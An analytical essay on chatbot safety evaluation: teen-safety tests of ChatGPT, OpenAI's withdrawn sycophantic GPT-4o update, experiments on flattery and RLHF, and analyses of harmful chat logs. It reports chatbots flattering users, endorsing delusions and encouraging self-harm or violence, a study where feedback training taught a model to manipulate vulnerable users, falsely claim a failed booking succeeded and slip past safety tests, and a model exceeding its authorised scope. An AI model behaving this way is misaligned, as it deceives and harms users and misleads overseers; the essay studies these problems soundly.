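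Testing the old and new versions with the same prompts was itself a controlled comparison. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the researchers wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. The old version gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases and the new one in 23%. If the researchers sent each prompt once to each version, chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in 40. Referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%.

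Other replies got better. The new version refused explicit sexual role-play, and it advised a tester who described dangerous signs of an eating disorder to tell their mother and see a paediatrician. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that Tom Siegel, who led the work, told the radio network NPR that answers in a crisis were generally shorter and had better substance. Counting hotline numbers therefore measures only part of a reply's quality.

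The testers also found a mild failure that a red-teamer given ordinary instructions would probably not have looked for. When one wrote that their friends thought they talked to the chatbot too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." A tester playing a lonely teenager can find a reply that might encourage dependence, but only a study of real teenagers could show whether it does.

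The result about parental alerts is harder to interpret. When a teenager's conversation suggests serious danger, OpenAI's staff are supposed to review it and then notify a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. The researchers linked a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and talked for up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reports that none of these conversations led to an alert. The researchers eventually got alerts on older accounts that had weeks of relevant conversation history.

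On one reading, the safeguard failed, because a parent may well link accounts on the day they become worried about their child, when an alert would matter most. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* mentions an earlier test, run by the Family Online Safety Institute in November 2025 and also using a simulated teenager, that found delayed enforcement of OpenAI's parental controls. Common Sense Media also had little reason to be needlessly harsh, as the OpenAI Foundation partly funds its institute that ran the test.

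On the other reading, the researchers tested an unusual situation. OpenAI objected to the method, saying that alerts can take a few hours to start working after a parent links an account and that a technical problem may have delayed them further. Most teenagers who confide in ChatGPT presumably have accounts that are weeks or months old, and the alerts did arrive on accounts like those. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the institute replied that OpenAI had confirmed before the test that the features were fully launched. Both statements could be true, because a company can launch a feature for everyone and still need several hours to switch it on for each new pair of linked accounts.

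Twelve accounts also don't establish how often alerts fail. If the accounts were independent trials, zero alerts in 12 would mean, with 95% confidence, that alerts reach parents in fewer than about 22% of such conversations. But a single technical fault could have affected all twelve, in which case they amount to little more than one trial.

The old accounts had existed for longer and also contained weeks of relevant conversations, so either their age or the accumulated signs of distress might explain the alerts. The researchers could separate these explanations by linking new accounts, waiting a day and then holding the same conversations, and by repeating the conversations on month-old accounts used only for homework. If alerts worked after a day's wait, the fault would be a short gap in protection, which OpenAI could fix or at least warn parents about. If alerts came only after weeks of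 distressed messages, they would not protect a teenager whose first cry for help was also the most urgent.

Test accounts with no history could also make a system look safer than it is. In an earlier assessment of ChatGPT, Common Sense Media found that the chatbot did well in short exchanges but that its safety features weakened during long conversations, especially when teenagers built elaborate scenarios. A researcher who tests a new account for an hour may therefore see safer replies, as well as fewer alerts, than an established user would.

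## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: expert unease against good user ratings

Before OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, users in an A/B test liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI trusted the users and released the update, then withdrew it within days because it had made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic.

OpenAI published a detailed account of the episode on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times and described the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Together the two accounts show fairly precisely who examined the model and what they noticed.

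### How OpenAI trained the update

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from 29 April, gives ChatGPT's user base as 500 million people a week. To turn a raw language model into a chatbot, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good replies and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful or safe, or whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Others reflect whether users like the reply. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the chatbot's personality.

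OpenAI usually tests many small changes separately and then combines the promising ones into a single model. The April update combined changes to how the model learned from user feedback, how it used its memory of earlier conversations, and how recent its data was, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give replies in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

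It is unclear how new the use of ratings in training was. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on them before, since it had collected them for a couple of years. But in its April statement OpenAI described thumbs-up ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so the update may only have increased their use. Employees similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the teams who analysed the update afterwards decided they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

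### Who saw what before the release

| Who or what examined the update | What they looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, on fixed prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| In-house model designers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it felt slightly off |
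| Users in the A/B test | Their own everyday requests | They liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| The public | Their own everyday requests | Many complained about flattery within two days |

The uneasy testers were experienced model designers rather than red-teamers, and nobody had asked them to break the model. They knew the Model Spec well and talked to each new model before its launch, a practice OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". They were supposed to judge whether the model seemed helpful and respectful, and to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss.

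OpenAI does not say that it red-teamed this update. It describes red teaming as a step for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle. Red-teamers following their usual instructions might not have helped much anyway, because the safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users rather than people asking for, say, an opinion of their business plan. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the launch process, and no launch test measured sycophancy.

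The accounts disagree about how specific the designers' worry was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought the candidate model, known internally as HH, felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

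Both accounts could be true. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a team can discuss a problem in a chat channel without recording it as an objection to a launch. The difference still matters, because a colleague could quickly test a tester's claim that a model praises bad ideas, while a comment that it feels odd gives the person deciding on the launch very little to check.

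The update had scored well and users liked it, but OpenAI's managers then had to decide whether to hold it back because of what the company calls "the subjective flags of the expert testers". They released it, and OpenAI now says this was the wrong call. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results override the vibe checks.

### Four days in public

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April, without announcing it beforehand, and finished on Friday. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that over the weekend people noticed ChatGPT had become overly agreeable, and that its praise was often inappropriate and made them uncomfortable. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

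According to OpenAI, the model not only gave silly compliments but also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This quickly reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

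The A/B users approved of the update and the public complained about it, although they were the same kind of people using the same model. The A/B users had only a few ways to tell OpenAI what they thought, namely thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and how they used the product. Somebody who found the praise creepy could press thumbs-down, but that rating was averaged with all the others. After the release, the same person could post a screenshot, and thousands of others could recognise what had happened to them.

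The large number of users also helped. If one user in a thousand is unhappy, the average in an A/B test barely changes, but among 500 million weekly users that is half a million people.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as OpenAI's most vocal users, so they weren't a representative sample. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what people write about ChatGPT's flattery. In roughly 9% of the discussions, users expressed serious concerns, for example that the chatbot would validate harmful thoughts or encourage people to cut off friends and relatives. Others valued the validation, and some used the chatbot as an easily available form of therapy.

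The public also reacted more to a sudden change than to sycophancy itself. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written during the episode that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. The company kept it because it didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went on talking to a model that OpenAI considered too sycophantic, though less so than the one it had withdrawn, and there was no comparable outcry.

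### Why approval was weak evidence

A good A/B result is useful evidence against many faults. If an update made ChatGPT slower or worse at writing code, users would give it lower ratings or use it less. Sycophancy is different because people tend to enjoy it. An update that flatters users and one that helps them better can both earn more thumbs-up ratings, so a developer can't tell from a rise in ratings which one it has built.

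The way OpenAI trained the model made the problem worse. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, then used the same kind of ratings as evidence for the launch. A model that has learned to earn users' approval will do well on those ratings, however it earns that approval.

The return rate had a similar weakness, because people come back to a flattering companion as well as to a useful tool. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced measures of how often people came back, and by April 2025 the product team treated daily and weekly return rates as an important yardstick. According to four employees, users of HH were more likely to come back every day, which OpenAI counted in its favour. But the update's fault was that it pushed too hard to keep people talking, so the higher return rate could equally have been a symptom of that fault.

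User ratings were also limited by their timing. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user rates a reply seconds after reading it. If the reply encouraged them to send an angry message to their boss, they will only find out later whether that was good advice, and they are unlikely to go back and change the rating.

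### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Experiments support this explanation, with some limits. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 2,405 people advice about personal disputes across three experiments. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to endorse their behaviour about as often as leading commercial models do, or to disapprove of it.

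Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the model more and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. But the same replies made their judgement worse. In the live conversations, participants who received endorsement were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they evidently did not see its replies as flattery.

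This is close to the pattern that would mislead an A/B test, in which quality ratings and return rates go up while something that nobody measures goes down. However, participants only said they intended to return, and the study compared the endorsing chatbot only with a disapproving one, so part of the gap may show that people dislike being told off. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

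In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order, and then chose which one they would like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with about a third if participants had no preference, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

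The same team also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal topics every other day with one of the three chatbots, while a control group had no such conversations. Throughout, people with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the neutral one. They also ended up less satisfied with their contact with real people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, and participants did not spend less time with others. Even so, the study suggests that a longer A/B test would not by itself have prevented OpenAI's mistake, because the sycophantic version would have had higher session ratings throughout.

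Naveed and Fain (2026, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*) built four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. One prioritised accuracy over agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one was extremely sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on a general knowledge test. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the version that prioritised accuracy ended the exchange with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the extremely sycophantic one.

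Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three contested policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The accurate assistant did worst. Its users rated it 3.66 for respect on a five-point scale, against 4.47 for the extremely sycophantic version, and they were the least satisfied. But neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the unmodified model, which was already quite sycophantic. On one test where 50% would be neutral, the unmodified model agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time.

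If that result carries over to GPT-4o, flattery may not explain why the A/B users liked the April update. The test presumably compared HH with a version that was already too agreeable, so the extra praise might have added nothing to the ratings, which could have risen because of real improvements. However, with about 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a small gain that a test on many thousands of users would detect. Their instructions also changed both the assistant's warmth and its willingness to disagree, so they cannot tell which change people minded.

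It makes little difference to the launch decision who is right, though, because OpenAI needed a measurement that would have fallen if the model had become sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues' evidence suggests that user ratings would have risen, and Naveed and Fain's suggests that they would have stayed about the same.

Users could have provided that measurement if OpenAI had asked them a different question. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), researchers asked people how sycophantic a chatbot was, including how uncritically it agreed and how obsequious it was. People rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher than those designed not to be. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating of a sycophantic chatbot was higher than about 99% of the ratings of the others. GG and HH surely differed less than chatbots designed to be opposites, but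 a short questionnaire for users in the A/B test would still have been easy to try.

### Learning from users' ratings

Training on approval can create sycophancy as well as hide it. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that sycophancy increases if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among those the second model scores highly.

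Suppose, for example, that 30% of a model's possible replies to a certain kind of question flatter the user. If flattering replies make up 45% of the top-scoring tenth, training the model to write more replies like the top tenth will raise the share of flattering replies from 30% towards 45%. If they make up 30% of the top tenth, the share will stay at 30%. The share can rise even if the people who rate replies favour flattery only slightly.

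Models that predict human preferences don't always reward sycophancy. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports preliminary tests in which one such model, Starling-RM, did not reward sycophantic feedback. A chatbot trained with it was only marginally more sycophantic than the model it came from. Whether training on preferences produces sycophancy depends on whose preferences are used and what other goals compete with them. This fits OpenAI's diagnosis that the thumbs-up signal did harm by weakening another signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

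A more troubling possibility is that a model learns to flatter only the people who respond to flattery. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users asked a therapy chatbot about things they were tempted to do, such as taking drugs, and gave it a thumbs-up for encouraging them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to give that encouragement. In another setting, it learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed, because users who heard about the error gave it a thumbs-down.

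The researchers then made only a small minority of the therapy users reward bad advice and described those users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from these descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The manipulative models often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the behaviour but improved scores on the safety tests.

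Other language models played all the users in these experiments, and the clues about who was vulnerable were much more obvious than they would be in real life. The experiments therefore show what training on ratings can do, but not what it did at OpenAI. They do suggest that OpenAI was lucky that the April update flattered nearly everyone, including people who recognized the flattery, mocked it and posted the results. If it had flattered only the 2% of users who badly wanted to hear that they were right, the A/B test would have looked just as good, and few people would have had reason to complain.

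### How much should the testers' unease have counted?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the testers' unease and the users' approval fit together. Suppose 5% of proposed updates are bad, meaning they have a fault, such as sycophancy, serious enough to justify holding them back. Expert testers feel uneasy about 70% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. Because users like flattery, 90% of bad updates get a good A/B result, compared with 70% of good ones.

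Of 10,000 updates, 500 would be bad and 9,500 good. The testers would feel uneasy about 350 of the bad ones and 1,900 of the good ones:

chance that an update is bad, given uneasy testers = 350 ÷ (350 + 1,900) ≈ 15.6%

Next, keep only the updates that also get a good A/B result, which leaves 90% of the 350 and 70% of the 1,900, or 315 and 1,330:

chance that it is bad, given uneasy testers and a good A/B result = 315 ÷ (315 + 1,330) ≈ 19%

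Under these assumptions, the testers' unease triples the estimated risk that the update is bad, and the good A/B result raises it slightly more. The effect of the A/B result depends on the kind of fault. If bad updates usually annoyed users and got good A/B results only 30% of the time, the same result would lower the risk from 15.6% to about 7%. User approval was poor evidence in April 2025 because the update had a fault that users like. The calculation also assumes that the testers' unease and the A/B result are independent among bad updates and among good ones.

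At a 19% risk, a company that held back every such update would delay about four good ones for every bad one it stopped. That is worthwhile only if releasing a bad update does more than about four times the harm of delaying a good one. The harm was probably much greater than that, because there were 500 million weekly users, many of them asking for personal advice, and a delay need only last as long as it takes to check the update.

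The testers' unease could have been most valuable in prompting further checks. Suppose OpenAI had also had a direct test for sycophancy that caught 80% of bad updates and wrongly flagged 5% of good ones. Of the 1,645 updates with uneasy testers and good A/B results, it would flag 252 bad ones and about 67 good ones, so a flagged update would have a 79% chance of being bad. Tests for sycophancy already existed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But someone would have had to know to test for sycophancy, so it matters whether the Model Behavior team named the problem or only sensed that something was wrong.

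The main objection to this reasoning concerns the 20%. Nobody seems to have published how often expert testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI gave no such figure in its account. The conclusion changes a great deal with it:

| Share of good updates that make testers uneasy | Chance of a bad update, given uneasy testers | After a good A/B result as well |
|---|---|---|
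| 5% | 42% | 49% |
| 20% | 15.6% | 19% |
| 60% | 5.8% | 7.3% |

If designers complain about the tone of most new models, which is quite possible since judging tone is part of their job, their complaints are weak evidence of a real problem and OpenAI was right to discount them. The April case became famous because the testers turned out to be right. Other updates may have felt slightly off to someone, been released anyway and caused no trouble, and no one would have written a post-mortem about them.

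The 70% is just as uncertain. It would help to know what the same team thought of GG, which Altman also considered too sycophantic. If they had been comfortable with it, they missed at least one bad update, perhaps because they had gradually got used to a flattering model. Model Behavior had spent years making the chatbot warmer and more empathetic, and people in that position may notice a slow change less readily than a sudden one.

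A developer could estimate both figures by asking each tester to record a verdict before every launch and comparing the verdicts with what happened later. This would take a while, because GPT-4o had received only five major updates in the year since its launch, and a handful of cases is too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 20% from one of 60%.

### What OpenAI changed

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing. In some cases it would add an early "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to give feedback. It would announce even subtle updates and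 list their known limitations. In its earlier statement, it had also said it would change how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Most of these changes address what went wrong. The promise to act on testers' impressions is the most important and the hardest to verify, because OpenAI didn't say how many testers have to be uneasy, or how uneasy, before it stops a launch. The alpha phase could help if volunteers can write down what bothers them rather than only press a button, though people who sign up to try new versions of a chatbot are likely to be enthusiasts. The new sycophancy tests should catch another case as crude as HH, but the experiments with simulated users suggest they might miss a model that flatters only certain people.

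Some evidence suggests that the models themselves have improved. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but weaker when people described feeling addicted to a chatbot.

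Users were less pleased, and some said the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, the backlash led OpenAI to give GPT-4o back to paying subscribers, and the company didn't retire it permanently until February 2026. OpenAI gave declining use as the reason. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

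The commercial pressure that favoured HH has continued. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to four employees. The goals in a memo he linked to included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A year later, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article in the Hungarian technology outlet PCWPlus, reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict people when they are wrong.

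OpenAI has since held back a model because of its own tests. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that internal evidence can stop a major launch, but it was much easier than the one in April 2025. Testers can point to an action that a model took without permission, whereas the designers who disliked HH had mainly their own impressions. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI had used Astra yet, so there were also few users to disagree with the testers.

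## What conversation logs, complaints and lawsuits reveal after release

Conversation logs, complaints and lawsuits after a release have exposed failures that testers missed. But complaints, press stories and lawsuits mostly arise because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often failures happen.

### Two early launches

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users access to a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. Within days, some of them published long conversations in which it had turned hostile or declared its love for them. In a post about the first week, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and lead it to reply in a tone the company had not intended. It also admitted it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for entertainment. The company soon limited sessions to five questions and later raised the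 limit in steps.

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, reached US users in May 2024. Google later said it had red-teamed the feature and tested it on typical queries and a share of live traffic. Users still got an answer that recommended eating rocks, based on a satirical article, and one that suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, based on a forum post. According to Google, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread, and AI Overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. Few companies publish any failure rate, but this one leaves out wrong answers that broke no policy.

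### Nineteen people who reported harm

Unlike those faults, which anyone could see in a screenshot, harm that builds up slowly is visible only in a long record of one person's conversations, which researchers rarely get. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm from chatbot use. Some logs came through a survey the researchers advertised, and others from the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Where the logs recorded the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, the model affected by the sycophantic update of April 2025.

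Many of the conversations began with ordinary topics. One user was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings for it after it wrote love letters. Another asked for career advice and later started planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. A third came to believe, after a faulty explanation of physics, that they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. One of the 19 believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

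The researchers read the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as claim that the chatbot has feelings. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, check every message against the codes. To test its accuracy, they labelled 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code, with three people judging each message. The table gives the rates for five of the codes, averaged across the 19 users so that the heaviest user, who accounts for 31% of the messages, doesn't dominate the results.

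| What the message does | Sender | Share of that sender's messages | Model's flags that people confirmed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | Chatbot | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | Chatbot | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorses a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
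| Endorses a delusion | User | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

Moore and colleagues also combined their codes for sycophancy. They give two figures for the share of the chatbots' messages that had at least one of these codes, more than 70% and more than 80%.

Kappa is a statistic that measures how well two sets of judgements agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.613 among the human coders and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. This moderate agreement is not surprising, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a reply is grandiose or merely enthusiastic.

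The model's errors were mostly false positives. In 280 randomly selected messages, the model flagged 49 as matching the code being checked, while the majority of human coders flagged 25. The published rates may therefore be well above what human coders would have found, especially for vague codes such as grand significance. The rate for claims of sentience looks much more reliable, because human coders confirmed nearly every flag.

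The same caution applies to the most alarming results. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. After users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence 16.7% of the time and encouraged it 33.3% of the time. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, perhaps by confusion with the figure for discouragement.)

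Two of the researchers read every user message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent and kept only the genuine ones, 69 suicidal and 82 violent. They did not check the chatbot's replies this way. In the test, people confirmed only 3 of the 10 replies that the model had flagged as facilitating violence and 3 of the 10 it had flagged as facilitating self-harm, so the true rates of such replies could be far lower. Only three of the 19 users sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones.

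Even so, at least one of the replies was plainly dangerous. A user who believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend threatened to kill its staff, and the chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then take revenge.

### What nineteen logs cannot establish

Moore and colleagues say their sample isn't representative. They studied people who had come forward about harm and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which is why all 19 logs contain them. Developers can't tell from the study whether such cases affect one user in a thousand or one in ten million.

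The study also cannot show which features of the conversations were dangerous, because it has no comparison group. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 18 of the 19 logs. That would be a strong warning sign if it happened in only two of 19 logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm, but a useless one if it happened in 18. The same problem applies to the 65% of replies that affirmed the user, since chatbots are often encouraging even in ordinary conversations, such as those about recipes.

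Researchers would struggle to recruit that comparison group, because few people volunteer a year of private conversations when nothing has happened to them. AI companies already hold both groups' logs. Moore and colleagues ask the companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which a user's behaviour looked worrying but no one reported harm. These cases would help most with the comparison, because they could show what separates a user who recovers from one who doesn't.

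### A week of conversations with Claude

A company that searches its own logs can also count the conversations in which nothing went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer site, Claude.ai, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, or lead them to let the chatbot make their moral judgements or personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

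A small Claude model first filtered out conversations unrelated to these risks, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each risk. The most common severe grade was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe grades for each of the other two risks occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs.

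The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness. In software development, which made up about 40% of all use, the rate was below 1%. (These figures include moderate cases, so they are not comparable with the 0.076%.) Because software development makes up so much of the traffic, a company that watched only the overall average could miss a large rise in failures in conversations about relationships.

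The study measures the potential for harm rather than actual harm. If a user asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship and sends it word for word, the conversation may be rated high for handing over a decision, even if the message said exactly what the user wanted. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a patient's trust in a doctor, which gives the doctor power over the patient but doesn't mean the doctor misuses it.

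Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. In about 50 conversations, users had sent messages Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many then said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these rates a probable lower bound, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell it so.

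However, errors by the grading model could push the rates up as well as down. A rate of 0.076% in 1.5 million conversations is about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly graded only one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those would be errors. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade, but that would include conversations the model graded "severe" and a person would have graded "moderate". When the model looked for users who treated Claude as their master, it also flagged conversations in which users had told Claude to call them "Master".

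Privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could not follow anyone over time. If a person asked Claude every night for a month whether their partner was lying to them, the data might show 30 unconnected conversations with mild or moderate grades. For the same reason, the study gives no rate per person. Suppose each user has 150 conversations a year. If the severe cases fell on users at random, about 11% of users would have at least one within the year. If they all fell on the same few people, the share could be below 0.1%. The published data cannot show which is closer to the truth, and so whether the better response is a general change to the model or finding and helping a small group.

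### Ratings again

The logs also record users' approval, the measure that had led OpenAI to release the GPT-4o update. Sharma and colleagues separately sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

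Approval fell below average only when users seemed to have noticed the problem. Conversations in which users showed signs of regretting an action or judgement got far fewer thumbs-up ratings than usual, but those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief got more, presumably because they hadn't realised they had been misled.

The sample covers only people who chose to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same question. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, which suggests it doesn't arise only because people give more thumbs-ups when they talk about their private lives.

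They also checked whether training would correct the problem by testing one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies in RLHF, on 360 invented prompts. Choosing the replies it scored highest neither raised nor lowered by much the share of replies that took over a user's judgement. The model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did not favor such replies as users appeared to.

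The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues could not separate the effect of the new models from changes in who was using Claude and who left ratings.

### How harm builds up over a conversation

In most of the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, the distortion grew as they continued. A typical user suggested something doubtful and asked whether it was true, the chatbot agreed emphatically, and the user built a larger claim on the answer. In one group of conversations, users moved from ordinary suspicions to elaborate stories of surveillance by relatives, colleagues and intelligence services over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, and the chatbot treated technical glitches and coincidental timing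 as proof. In another group, Sharma and colleagues found that users treated each endorsement as independent confirmation.

The likelihood ratio described earlier shows why that is a mistake. Suppose a user thinks an idea has a 1% chance of being right, and assumes that a chatbot would endorse a right idea 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. Each endorsement then triples the user's odds that the idea is right. Five endorsements multiply the odds by 3^5, or 243, which raises the chance from 1% to about 71%. If the chatbot in fact endorses 90% of all ideas, right or wrong, the correct ratio is 1 and the user should still be at 1%. Real people don't update this neatly, but the example shows that five mild replies, none of which would alarm a reviewer, can persuade a user more than a single outrageous one could.

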